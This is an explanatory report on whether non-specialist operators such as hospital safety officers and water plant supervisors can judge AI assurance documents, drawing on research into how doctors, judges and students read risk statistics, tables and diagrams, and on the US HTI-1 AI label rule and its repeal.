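# Can operators without machine-learning expertise judge assurance claims about their AI?

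## What is an operator asked to judge, and what would count as judging it?

An assurance claim states that a system is safe, or performs well enough, for a stated use. Someone offers it, with evidence, to a person who must rely on it. Engineers have made such claims about reactors, railways and aircraft for decades, and developers now make them about artificial intelligence (AI). The recipient is often an operator, which is an organisation, such as a hospital or a water company, that runs an AI system in its own service but did not build it. An operator may employ nobody who could examine how the system works, so it judges the claim largely from documents.

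### Two buyers

A hospital in England might want to buy a triage tool for its emergency department. The tool uses what the nurse records on arrival, such as age, pulse and main complaint, to estimate how likely the patient is to need critical care. Two National Health Service (NHS) standards apply to the purchase, DCB0129 for the manufacturer and DCB0160 for the hospital. *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) explains that the manufacturer must give the hospital a clinical safety case report, and the hospital must then assess the risks of using the product in its own setting. Both must also appoint a clinical safety officer. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer must be a senior clinician with a current professional registration.

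This officer would sign the acceptance with years of experience in medicine or nursing and some training in clinical risk, but not necessarily any in machine learning. The standards offer limited help. Their current versions date from 2018, and NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that they do not adequately address AI. Health bodies still have a legal duty only to "have regard to" them. The standards apply if the triage tool is part of the hospital's record system, but not if the developer sells it as standalone medical device software. In that case, the developer can keep its risk file private as long as it discloses the risks that remain.

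The second buyer is an American water company that wants a controller to set its dose of disinfectant. Water Online's *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning To Wastewater Disinfection* describes a project to test machine-learning control of chloramination (disinfection with chlorine and ammonia) at full scale. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Operator Certification Guidelines Implementation Guidance* (2000), staff whose process decisions affect public health must hold a certificate. In that title, "operator" means an individual worker. To earn the certificate, they must pass an exam and have both on-the-job experience and a high school diploma, or an accepted substitute for either of those two. These rules cover who runs the plant, not who buys for it, so this example assumes that the certified supervisor in charge approves the purchase.

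Both signatories know a great deal about what the AI will act on, and they need to know fairly little about the AI itself to follow the rest. Developers don't write a machine-learning model's rules by hand. They take a large set of past cases, such as patients whose outcomes they know, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those outcomes well. The developers then measure its performance on cases they held back. That measurement holds for data like the test data, but may not hold for other data. Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, imagine a model trained on patients of a London hospital and then deployed in Tokyo, where it might do just as well or might systematically misclassify patients. A model can also become less accurate at the site where it is already in use. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence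 in Operational Technology* (2025), written for the owners of industrial plants, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partner agencies warn that models may lose accuracy as they meet data unlike their training data, and that a change in the production process can have the same effect.

### The four documents

The developer or a specialist contractor writes a verification report, claiming to have shown, by proof or exhaustive analysis, that the system satisfies a precisely stated property under stated assumptions. For the dosing controller, the property might be that it never commands more than 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre, provided that the flow meter reads correctly. This is the strongest and narrowest kind of claim on offer. Kaas and Habli point out that if the premises of a formal argument are true and its steps contain no mistake, the conclusion must be true, but that such arguments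 are abstractions and can omit the context on which safety depends. The reader has to ask whether the flow meter reads correctly in winter, and whether overdosing is the only worry, since a controller that satisfies this property could still underdose and let pathogens through.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The developer usually writes it, though the English hospital must also write its own after reading the supplier's. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965, after the 1957 Windscale reactor fire. They want managers, lawyers and clinicians, as well as engineers, to be able to use safety cases for AI. A safety case has a much wider scope than a verification report and can cover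 staffing, training and what happens when the model fails. It also requires more judgement from the reader, who must decide whether a long informal argument supports its conclusion and whether its author has missed a hazard. The practice is new among AI developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes adoption as limited, and cites an analysis of 20 organisations in which few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked that their documented controls worked in the real world.

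A model card is a short standard document in which the developer states a model's purpose, training data, tested performance and known limits. For the triage tool, the performance figure will probably be an AUROC, which is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) pooled four studies of adult emergency departments and found an AUROC of 0.874. Given one patient who went on to need critical care or deteriorate and one who did not, the tools scored the first patient higher about 87 times in 100. The clinical safety officer can't work out from this figure how many alerts to expect on a night shift or how many sick patients the tool will miss, because those depend on where the hospital sets the alarm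 threshold and how common the condition is among its patients.

A certificate comes from a third party, who attests that a product, process or organisation met a named standard on the day it was examined. It takes the least effort to read and gives the reader the least information. The buyer still has to find out what the standard covers, what the examiner looked at, and whether the product has changed since. Practice for AI is not settled, and some researchers want outside examiners to provide much more than a pass. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a template for a full assurance report, modelled on business accounting, and interview questions for everyone involved with a system. The paper reports trying the framework on a document-tagging tool in a private firm and a housing allocation tool in a public agency, and consulting six experts about it, and acknowledges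 that this testing is early.

### Five questions inside one claim

Whichever document arrives, "this system is safe for you" bundles together several questions, and they call for different kinds of knowledge.

| Question | Knowledge it mostly takes |
|---|---|
| Is the claim about our use? | The ward or the plant |
| Is the evidence sound? | Machine learning and statistics |
| Does the evidence support the claim? | Both |
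| Is the author honest? | Neither: contracts, incentives, track record |
| Does the claim still hold after an update? | Both |

On the first question, the signatories are better placed than the developer. The supervisor of a drinking-water plant will notice that a trial took place on wastewater. A clinical safety officer whose department treats many children doesn't need statistics to be troubled that Ashour and El-Banna found only two paediatric studies. A claim can also depend on who uses the system. Kaas and Habli give the example of a model that predicts when a patient can come off a ventilator. It may be acceptably safe in one hospital with trained staff, but moving it to another hospital, or giving it to untrained staff, can undermine the claim even if the software doesn't change. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a specific reason, like these, why a claim might be false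 or its evidence insufficient.

The soundness of the evidence is much harder for them to judge. Someone has to check that no test cases leaked into the training data, that the sample was large enough, and that the model is well calibrated, meaning that among patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk, about 20% do deteriorate. Ashour and El-Banna list deficient analysis, poor reporting of calibration and a lack of testing at outside sites as the main weaknesses of the published prediction studies they reviewed. Clinicians can still judge some of this evidence. If the developer counted admission to intensive care as the sign of critical illness, a nurse will know that admission also depends on whether a bed was free.

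Sound evidence can still fail to support a claim. In another of Kaas and Habli's illustrations, a developer says that the ventilator model is safe to deploy because its AUROC is 0.94. A fellow developer might accept this without explanation. A clinician would need to know what the number measures, why it is a fair measure of accuracy, and how that accuracy makes the system safe to use. The step from accuracy to safety is as much clinical as technical, and it is the weakest part of the inference. Ashour and El-Banna conclude that a high AUROC does not establish better patient outcomes or readiness for clinical use.

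How the developer expresses the evidence therefore affects who can judge it. The same review projects that, under assumed thresholds and rates of illness, AI triage could mean 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. In a department with 100,000 visits a year, that is roughly one to three extra false alarms a day. Checking the model behind these projected figures takes a statistician, but the charge nurse can judge whether the department could handle three more false alarms a day in return for catching perhaps one more critically ill patient. The nurse would have had no reason to consider that trade-off if given only an AUROC of 0.874.

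Operators assess the honesty of every supplier through references, past conduct and contract penalties, none of which are specific to AI. Selective reporting is probably a bigger problem than outright lies. A developer can report only the most flattering of several tests without writing anything false. Kaas and Habli say authors should not assert what they lack adequate evidence for, and in one of their imagined dialogues a developer tells a regulator which comparison the company never ran. An operator can't count on that much candour, but it can write some of it into the contract. CISA advises plants to require vendors to disclose how their products use AI and to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

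The last question arises because the product keeps changing after sign-off. Some developers advertise this as a feature. Water Online's *RLCore Unveils RLTune*, a company announcement, describes a "continual learning" layer for water plants that keeps adjusting itself in service. A certificate covers the system as it stood when the certificate was issued. Habli and colleagues argue that the owners of an AI safety case should keep revising it as they learn how the system performs in use. Plant staff can say what has changed around the model, such as a new source of water or a replaced sensor. They can also compare its outputs with other instruments, as CISA recommends. A specialist has to judge whether a retrained model still has the old one's properties.

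### When reading counts as judging

The clinical safety officer could work through all five questions, write careful notes, and still approve nearly everything suppliers send. So understanding a document, or feeling confident about it, is a poor test of judgement, and the reader's decisions are a better one. A claim is sound if it is true of the operator's own use and the evidence supports it. A reader judges meaningfully if they accept sound claims more often than unsound ones, by enough to change what the operator decides.

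An invented example shows how demanding this is. Suppose that 80 of the 100 products on the market are sound, and that a reader of their documents accepts 95% of the sound products (76) and 80% of the unsound ones (16). About 83% of the 92 products the reader accepts are sound, compared with 80% of all the products. The reader judges 80 products correctly, accepting 76 sound ones and refusing 4 unsound ones. Someone who accepted every product without reading anything would also be right about 80.

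A second reader also accepts 95% of the sound products but only 20% of the unsound ones. This reader accepts 76 sound products and 4 unsound ones, so an accepted product has a 95% chance of being sound. The two readers differ only in how often they accept unsound products. A reader's acceptance multiplies the odds that a product is sound by the acceptance rate for sound products divided by the rate for unsound ones. The starting odds are 4 to 1. The first reader's acceptance raises them to 4.75 to 1 (4 × 0.95/0.80), and the second reader's raises them to 19 to 1 (4 × 0.95/0.20).

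Whether a reader's verdict changes the decision depends on how sure the operator needs to be. A hospital that requires 90% confidence would reject the product without a reader's verdict. It would still reject it after the first reader's approval, but would buy it after the second reader's. A hospital that requires only 70% would buy the product without a verdict, but a refusal from the first reader would stop the purchase. The first reader refuses 8 products, 4 of which are sound, so a refusal lowers the chance of soundness to 50%. The first reader's verdict can therefore change the decision only if the operator requires between 50% and 83% confidence. For the second reader, the range is 20% to 95%.

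The starting figure also matters. If only half of the products were sound, the first reader's approval would raise the chance that a product is sound from 50% to 54%, and the second reader's would raise it to 83%. Operators will struggle to learn which kind of reader they employ, because a bad product may take years to fail and they never see how a good product they refused would have performed. Researchers can measure both rates by planting known flaws in some documents and counting how often readers approve documents with and without them.

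## How well do non-specialists read technical risk documents?

Most researchers have tested whether educated people draw the right conclusion from a statistic, a diagram or a page of a technical standard, which is a simpler test than planting flaws in assurance documents. They have asked doctors, judges, engineers and students about cancer screening, court evidence, computer security and the software in trains and aircraft.

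None of these experiments used a document about an AI system, so applying their results to AI means extrapolating from other fields. That is fairly safe where an AI document contains the same kind of number. A triage tool that flags patients produces false alarms and misses cases, just as a medical test does, so a clinician reading its error rates has to do the same arithmetic as one reading a mammogram's. The results are a much weaker guide to how well people read a safety case, where they have to follow a long argument.

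### What a positive test means

In 2007 the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, put a question to 160 gynaecologists on a continuing education course. As Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier and colleagues (2009), in Scientific American Mind's *Knowing Your Chances*, describe it, a woman has just had a positive result from a screening mammogram and wants to know how likely she is to have breast cancer. The gynaecologists had three facts about women in the region:

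- 1% of them have breast cancer. This is the prevalence, or base rate.
- Of those who have it, 90% test positive. This is the test's sensitivity.
- Of those who don't have it, 9% test positive anyway. This is the false-positive rate.

The gynaecologists could choose from four answers: about 81%, about nine in ten, about one in ten, or about 1%. The best answer is one in ten, and 21% chose it, slightly fewer than the 25% expected from random guessing. Another 60% chose 81% or nine in ten, and so told an imaginary patient that she very likely had cancer when she probably didn't.

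The people who answered "nine in ten" had probably mistaken the test's 90% sensitivity for the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer, which is what the patient wanted to know. Sensitivity is the chance that a woman who has cancer tests positive. In an essay for the Association for Psychological Science, Gigerenzer recalls that doctors who had to produce their own estimates in earlier experiments gave answers from 1% to 90%, so the news a patient received would have depended heavily on which doctor she saw.

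The problem becomes much easier when the reader replaces the percentages with counts of people, which Gigerenzer calls natural frequencies:

1. Take 1,000 women. With a prevalence of 1%, 10 of them have breast cancer and 990 don't.
2. Of the 10 women with cancer, 90% test positive. That makes 9 correct positive results.
3. Of the 990 women without cancer, 9% test positive. That makes about 89 false alarms.
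4. Altogether 98 women test positive, and 9 of them have cancer. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is 9/98, or about 9%.

The false-positive rate looks harmless beside the sensitivity because it is ten times smaller. But it applies to a group 99 times as large.

The share of positive results that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the prevalence, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate. Here that is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0891), which again gives about 9%. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value. For a system that raises alerts, it is the share of alerts that are correct.

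People find percentages much harder than natural frequencies, even though both give the same information. *Simple tools for understanding risks* attributes this to the groups the numbers refer to. Natural frequencies all refer to one group, in this case the 1,000 women, while the percentages refer to different groups (90% of the women with cancer, but 9% of the women without it). A reader who doesn't notice the switch will compare the two percentages directly. Counts therefore help only if they start from a single group. "90 in 100 women with cancer test positive, and 9 in 100 women without cancer do" uses counts, but it still switches groups and leaves out how common cancer is.

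The base rate can matter more than the quality of the test. Gigerenzer and colleagues give the example of an HIV test that detects 99.9% of infections and gives the correct result to 99.99% of people without the virus. About 1 in 10,000 low-risk men has HIV, so testing 10,000 of them should produce one true positive and one false positive. A low-risk man who tests positive therefore has only a 50% chance of having the virus. According to Gigerenzer's essay, most of the AIDS counsellors researchers tested believed a positive result meant certain infection.

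This has a practical consequence for any operator, because the base rate comes from its own patients or its own plant. Suppose that a clinic sees only women whom other doctors have already judged to be at high risk, and that 10% of them have breast cancer. With the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, 1,000 mammograms would produce 90 correct positives and 81 false alarms. The positive predictive value would be 53% instead of 9%. A supplier can't state that figure for a hospital without knowing who the hospital's patients are. (In reality, the test's error rates might also differ between the two groups.)

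### How much the counts help

After Gigerenzer taught 160 gynaecologists to translate percentages into natural frequencies, 87% of them chose the right answer, up from 21%. This is a very large improvement from a modest intervention, but the doctors were tested soon after a lesson on exactly this kind of problem. The same doctors answered before and after, with no untaught group for comparison, and some may have remembered that the answer was surprisingly low. We can't tell from this result how many would have made the translation for themselves a year later when reading a supplier's brochure.

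A smaller experiment tested the effect of format alone, without teaching. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which Ros Bramwell, a psychologist at the University of Liverpool, asked obstetricians how likely it was that an unborn child had Down syndrome after a positive test. Only one of the 21 obstetricians given percentages answered correctly, compared with 13 of the 20 given natural frequencies. The groups were small, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference between 5% and 65%. The result suggests that writers can fix much of the problem by changing how they present the numbers, without retraining their readers.

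A review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, also found that both health professionals and consumers understood natural frequencies better than probabilities (cited in Gigerenzer, 2011, *What are natural frequencies?*). Still, 7 of Bramwell's 20 obstetricians gave a wrong answer even with natural frequencies, and they were specialists reading about a test in their own field.

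### Numbers that answer a different question

The gynaecologists had the right facts but combined them badly. A reader can also understand a number and still take it as evidence for something it doesn't show. *Do Physicians Understand Cancer Screening Statistics?* (Wegwarth, Schwartz and colleagues, 2012) tested this on 412 American primary care doctors, using two kinds of statistic common in material promoting cancer screening.

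Five-year survival is the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis. Mortality is the share of the whole population that dies of the cancer. The two are easy to confuse, but screening can raise the survival rate without postponing any deaths. Wegwarth and colleagues explain two ways this happens.

Suppose a group of patients with cancer are diagnosed at 67, after developing symptoms, and all die at 70. Their five-year survival is 0%. If screening had found the same cancers at 60 and the patients had still died at 70, their five-year survival would have been 100%. This is called lead-time bias, because the patients would have known about their cancer for longer but wouldn't have lived any longer.

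Screening also finds cancers that would never have caused any harm, which is called overdiagnosis. Suppose that 1,000 people have a progressive cancer and 400 are alive five years later, a survival rate of 40%. Screening then finds another 2,000 people with cancers that will never progress. All 2,000 are alive after five years, so the survival rate rises to 2,400 out of 3,000, or 80%, even though the same 600 people have died.

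Each doctor in the experiment read about two imaginary screening tests, in random order. One raised five-year survival from 68% to 99%. The other reduced deaths from cancer from 2 to 1.6 per 1,000 people. Both sets of figures came from real data on prostate cancer, though the doctors didn't know that. Only the reduction in deaths is evidence that screening saves lives, but the doctors preferred the other test:

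| | Test with better survival | Test with fewer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors who said it saves lives | 80% | 60% |
| Doctors who would definitely recommend it | 69% | 23% |

The size of the numbers may explain some of this gap. A rise of 31 percentage points looks enormous, while preventing 0.4 deaths per 1,000 people is a small benefit. A doctor could reasonably be lukewarm about it, so the 23% isn't necessarily a mistake. The 69% is harder to defend, because those doctors were ready to recommend a test that might not have helped anyone.

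The researchers also asked the doctors which statistics prove that screening saves lives. Lower mortality in a randomised trial does, and 81% of the doctors said so. But 76% also said that better survival proves it, and 47% said that finding more cancers does, though neither is proof. If a hospital relied on readers like these to judge claims, their approval would multiply the odds that a claim was sound by only 81/76, or about 1.07, which would raise odds of 4 to 1 to about 4.3 to 1.

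Extra information made the doctors' judgments worse. Of the doctors, 68% became more likely to recommend the first test when they learned that it also increased the share of cancers found at the earliest stage from 36% to 54%, though even a harmful test could increase that share. The experiment used imaginary tests, and the doctors might have looked more carefully before recommending a real one. But clinicians could easily make the same mistake with AI. A supplier could truthfully claim that its diagnostic tool finds more early cancers, and many clinicians would probably take this as proof that the tool saves lives.

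### Big percentages and small risks

An author who reports the right outcome can still mislead readers by how they express a change in risk. In 1995 a British drug safety committee warned that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. According to Gigerenzer and colleagues, the risk had gone from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Both "a 100% increase" (relative risk) and "one more in 7,000" (absolute risk) describe this change correctly. Many women heard the first version and stopped taking the pill, which led to an estimated 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year.

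Doctors respond to this framing too. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a review by the psychologist Judith Covey, in which 91% of Danish general practitioners would recommend a drug when they saw its benefit as a relative reduction in risk, compared with 63% when they saw the same benefit as an absolute reduction. A reader can calculate the relative reduction from the two absolute risks, but can't calculate the absolute risks from the relative reduction alone. A 50% reduction could mean that deaths fall from 200 to 100 in 10,000 patients, or from two to one.

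A document can mislead readers further when it mixes relative and absolute risks. One leaflet about hormone replacement therapy told women that the therapy reduced colorectal cancer by more than 50%, a relative figure, and that it might increase breast cancer by 0.6% (six in 1,000), an absolute figure. The therapy prevented fewer than six cases of colorectal cancer per 1,000 women, so it caused more cancers than it prevented. Of 80 women who read the leaflet, 60 concluded the opposite. Anyone comparing the benefits and harms in a supplier's document should check that both use the same scale and the same starting group.

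### Judges and error rates

Unlike doctors, who receive some training in statistics, judges in the United States often have to assess scientific evidence without any. Since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision in 1993, federal judges have had to decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear, and many states have adopted the same approach. The criteria the court suggested include whether a theory is falsifiable (a test could show it to be wrong), how often a method gives wrong results, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it.

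In *Asking the gatekeepers*, Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001) surveyed a representative sample of 400 state judges about these criteria. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers, but only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and only 4% of error rates. A clear understanding is a demanding standard, so some of the others may have had a rough idea, and the survey is 25 years old. Even so, nearly all of these judges, whose job includes weighing evidence, couldn't properly explain error rates, which are central to almost any claim about an AI system's performance.

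The judges gave more weight to general acceptance than to the other criteria. This is understandable, since a judge can find out whether scientists accept a method without understanding how it works. Operators who buy AI may well do the same by relying on a certificate or on which other hospitals use the product. This can be sensible, but it means judging other people instead of the evidence, and it works only if those people have checked the evidence.

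In these studies, educated readers repeatedly confused one rate with another, ignored the base rate, overreacted to relative changes, and accepted a statistic because it sounded relevant. Natural frequencies work well against the first two errors, and absolute risks reduce the third. Neither format would have helped the doctors who trusted survival rates, because survival rates were the wrong evidence however clearly they were presented.

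### Tables, diagrams and prose

Assurance documents also contain lists of hazards, the events that might cause them and the measures meant to prevent them. Engineers have tested how best to lay out this information, mostly in computer security. Industrial risk assessments tend to use tables, while academic researchers have often preferred diagrams in which arrows connect an attacker to a weakness, an unwanted event and the thing it damages.

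In *Model Comprehension for Security Risk Assessment*, Labunets, Massacci and colleagues compared risk assessments presented as tables with ones presented as diagrams, in experiments with 69 and then 83 students in Italy and Brazil. The students read a risk assessment for an online bank or a healthcare network and answered questions about it, such as which assets a particular incident could harm. The researchers measured recall, the share of the correct items that a reader found, and precision, the share of a reader's answers that were correct. Average recall with tables was 0.89 in the first study and 0.88 in the second, compared with 0.73 and 0.68 with diagrams. Precision was also higher with tables, but by a smaller margin.

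The tables had written column headings, but the diagrams used icons, and the students may have forgotten what the icons meant. To test this, Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi (2017), in *Graphical vs. Tabular Notations for Risk Models*, added a third format, a diagram with written labels instead of icons. They also recruited 61 professionals, with more than nine years of work experience on average, and gave each of them one of the three formats.

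| Format | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Diagram with written labels | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Diagram with icons | 0.62 | 0.68 |

If the assessment contained 50 relevant facts, an average reader would find 46 of them in the table and 31 in the diagram with icons. The labels seem to explain part of the difference, but with groups of about 20, the improvement in recall from icons to labels was inconclusive. The researchers also discarded five of their 12 questions because they had accidentally used the table's wording in the questions for people with diagrams. Of their readers, 44% had doctorates and half rated themselves as proficient or expert in risk assessment, so people with less experience might do worse with all three formats.

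Diagrams seem to help more when the alternative is dense prose. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Understanding of Safety Compliance Needs with Models*, de la Vara, Marín and colleagues (2017) gave 16 computing students two-page extracts from safety standards for aircraft and railway software. Each student read one extract as text and the other as a diagram, and tried to pick out 11 requirements from each. Their scores, which combined recall and precision, were 17% higher on average with diagrams, but with so few students the difference could have been due to chance. De la Vara, Marín and colleagues (2020) followed up with 20 students and a different style of diagram in *An empirical evaluation of the use of models...*, and found a statistically significant improvement of 22%. They caution that experienced practitioners might give different results.

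These findings are compatible with those of Labunets and colleagues. Tables are better than diagrams for looking things up, and diagrams are probably better than prose. None of these experiments compared tables directly with prose, but it would be surprising if prose did better. An operator that wants its staff to find particular hazards quickly would do well to ask the supplier for a table.

Asking people which format they like is a poor way to choose one. In two earlier experiments that Labunets and colleagues mention from their own work, participants consistently thought that visual methods worked better, although the methods were about equally effective. In the 2020 experiment by de la Vara and colleagues, the students scored higher with diagrams but were undecided about whether diagrams were easier to understand than text.

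Some changes to the layout make little difference to accuracy. Volden-Freberg and Erdogan (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models*, divided 16 computing students and graduates into two groups. Both groups saw the same diagrams of attacks on a web application, with the risks marked by icons for one group and by words for the other. The icon group averaged 17.1 out of 27 and the word group averaged 17.9, which is no real difference. The icon group spent 23% less time per task, but the software recorded only group averages, so it's hard to know how much of this came from one or two quick readers.

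Participants were better at finding information in the diagrams than at explaining what it meant. Across both groups, they earned about 81% of the available points on the six tasks that mainly involved spotting or counting things, such as the number of messages an attacker had altered. They earned only 52% on the other seven, which involved interpretation, such as explaining how the attacker caused the damage, even though they had a background in computing and the diagrams contained the answers. Time limits may have hurt scores more on these harder tasks.

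In *Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements*, Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues tested how well people could read and change attack-defence trees, which break down an attacker's goal into steps and show the countermeasure for each. After watching a training video, 25 students and academics correctly answered 91% of yes-or-no questions about realistic trees, where guessing would have scored about 50%. When they had to change a tree, for example by adding everything needed to represent a new situation, they succeeded 61% of the time. Reading a risk model is easier than working out what should be in it, even for people who have just learned the notation and know what they are supposed to add.

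### Finding a fact and noticing a gap

Most of these experiments measured how well people find facts stated in a document. A person who has to approve an AI system also needs to notice omissions. For example, the supplier may have reported how many sick patients its tool catches but not how many false alarms it raises, or may have tested the tool only on adults. Nothing on the page prompts the reader to realise that a fact is missing or that the decision depends on it.

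High extraction scores are weak evidence that a reader would notice a hazard missing from a risk assessment. Labunets and colleagues calculated recall by dividing the number of correct items a reader found by the number of correct items in the assessment. A hazard left out of the assessment would not have counted in either number, so a reader could have scored a perfect 1.0 and still approved a system with a serious unlisted hazard.

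| Study | What the readers had to do | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Labunets and colleagues, students | Find items in a risk assessment | Extraction |
| Labunets and colleagues, professionals | Find items in a risk assessment | Extraction |
| De la Vara and colleagues, both experiments | Pick out requirements from a safety standard | Extraction |
| Volden-Freberg and Erdogan | Count and explain parts of a diagram | Extraction and interpretation |
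| Broccia and colleagues | Answer questions about a tree, then change it | Extraction and construction |
| Gigerenzer and colleagues, mammogram question | Combine three stated percentages | Reasoning from stated facts |
| Gatowski and colleagues | Explain scientific criteria | Background knowledge |
| Wegwarth and colleagues | Judge a screening test from incomplete evidence | Noticing omissions, indirectly |

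The experiment by Wegwarth and colleagues comes closest to testing whether people notice missing information. The doctors who read that a test improved survival weren't told whether it reduced deaths, so they should not have concluded that it saved lives, but 80% did. Similarly, 91% of the Danish general practitioners who saw only the relative benefit of a drug were willing to recommend it, even though they didn't know how common the illness was without it. Neither group had to say what was missing, so some of the doctors may have noticed the gap and answered anyway.

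The participants in these experiments were doctors reading about medicine. A clinical safety officer would presumably find it even harder to notice a gap in the machine-learning evidence, though not a gap that concerned the ward. The experiments suggest that people often fail to use their expertise in the setting when a document contains an impressive number, but they give no reason to think that this expertise is useless.

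One remedy is to give readers a list of questions to ask. Gigerenzer and colleagues advise patients to ask what outcome a risk refers to, over what period, how big it is in absolute terms, whether it applies to people like them, and what harm could come from finding out. With small changes, the same questions would work for an AI product. A hospital could ask what counts as a correct alert, how long the test lasted, how many alerts to expect per 1,000 of its own patients, whether the test included patients like these, and what harm the false alarms would cause.

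Another remedy is to make the author fill in a standard form. A drug facts box, for example, is a short table that compares the benefits and side effects seen in people who took a drug with what happened to people who didn't. Arkes and Gaissmaier, who studied the public uproar over an expert panel's report on cancer screening, suggest that such panels could communicate better by adding facts boxes or pictographs (rows of small figures representing people) to their statistics. Their suggestion draws on psychological research into why people find anecdotes more persuasive than statistics and misjudge tests for rare conditions.

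More importantly for an operator, a fixed form could make missing information easier to notice. If every box has a row for deaths, a supplier that reports only survival leaves that row blank. The reader then only has to spot an empty cell, and people are fairly good at finding things in tables. Natural frequencies help in the same way, because writing "of 1,000 patients, 10 have the condition" states the base rate. This is an inference from how the formats work, and it would be easy to test by removing facts from some documents and counting how many readers object.

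Clear presentation won't persuade everyone. *Ovarian Cancer Screening*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's announcement of a 2018 study, describes American gynaecologists who overestimated the benefits of screening and underestimated its harms, years after the results of a large trial were published. Odette Wegwarth, who led the study, says that even a transparent presentation of the evidence didn't reach all of them, and that researchers don't yet know why. A form also reveals only the gaps that its designer anticipated. If it has no row for patients' ages, a developer that tested its tool only on adults can fill in every cell without disclosing that limit.

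## Do hospitals read and use labels on AI tools?

American hospitals have had a standard form for describing AI tools since January 2025. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies the software that hospitals use for patient records. Its HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, required certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis, to give users 31 facts about that tool. The rule calls these facts "source attributes", and most people call the list a model card or a label. In October 2026 ONC published another rule, HTI-5, which abolishes the requirement. One of its main reasons was that clinicians hardly ever looked at the labels.

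### Two years of compulsory labels

Vendors don't have to certify their record software, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. More than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to the law firm Mintz's summary, *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). HTI-1 therefore affected almost every hospital in the country, but it covered only the AI tools that record vendors supplied with their own products. A company that sold a triage tool separately did not have to meet the rule's transparency requirements.

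The vendors thought this was unfair. In April 2025, three and a half months after the labels became compulsory, their trade body, the EHR Association, wrote to ONC that it was "simply unacceptable" to impose strict requirements on certified software and not on the many other technology companies in the field. (ONC could also have answered this complaint by extending the labels to everyone, but it says it lacks the authority.)

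ONC proposed HTI-5 on 29 December 2025 and took comments until the end of February. Gayed (2026) reports in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an article for investors, that the proposal would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria, but the final version removes only 14. ONC revised seven others, including the one that contained the label requirement. Pennic (2026) explains in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that vendors will no longer have to display the attributes or keep them up to date. They also will not face federal audits of how they manage the tools' risks and watch for declining accuracy.

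ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a Nonalgorithmic blog post about the repeal, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026.

### What the label shows

Vendors could work from a template called "Model Facts", a label that the Duke Institute for Health Innovation published in March 2020, first for a sepsis model called Sepsis Watch. The institute's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* describes it as the first product label for AI in healthcare. HTI-1 cited the label several times, and Duke had to add only a few fields to cover all 31 attributes. Anyone may copy or adapt the template for free.

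The attributes in Nonalgorithmic's summary fall naturally into six groups. The entries below are invented examples for a triage tool like the one the English hospital bought, and the last column shows roughly who could judge each entry.

| Group of attributes | Invented entry | Who can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Who built the tool and who paid for it | Built and funded by the vendor | Nurse manager |
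| Intended use and patients | Flags adults likely to need critical care within 24 hours | Nurse manager |
| Known risks and limits | Less accurate if blood pressure is missing | Nurse manager |
| Data the tool learned from | 300,000 visits to four city teaching hospitals, 2018 to 2022 | Nurse manager and statistician |
| Validation and performance | AUROC of 0.87 at two other hospitals; catches 80% of critically ill patients; 12% of alerts are correct | Mostly a statistician |
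| Maintenance and monitoring | Vendor checks accuracy once a year | Nurse manager and statistician |

A nurse manager can act on the first three rows without help. If nurses in the department often take blood pressure late, the manager knows that the tool will often perform at its worst. The manager of a small rural department can also see that four city teaching hospitals are a poor match for their own. The manager would need a statistician to judge how much that mismatch is likely to affect accuracy, and whether 300,000 visits included enough critically ill patients.

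The funding entry can alert a reader to a conflict of interest. Nonalgorithmic gives the example of a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance, and the vendors earn part of the savings from denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved more than half of them, which raised the total to 84%. This doesn't prove that the payment arrangement caused the AI's low approval rate, but a buyer would want to know about the arrangement.

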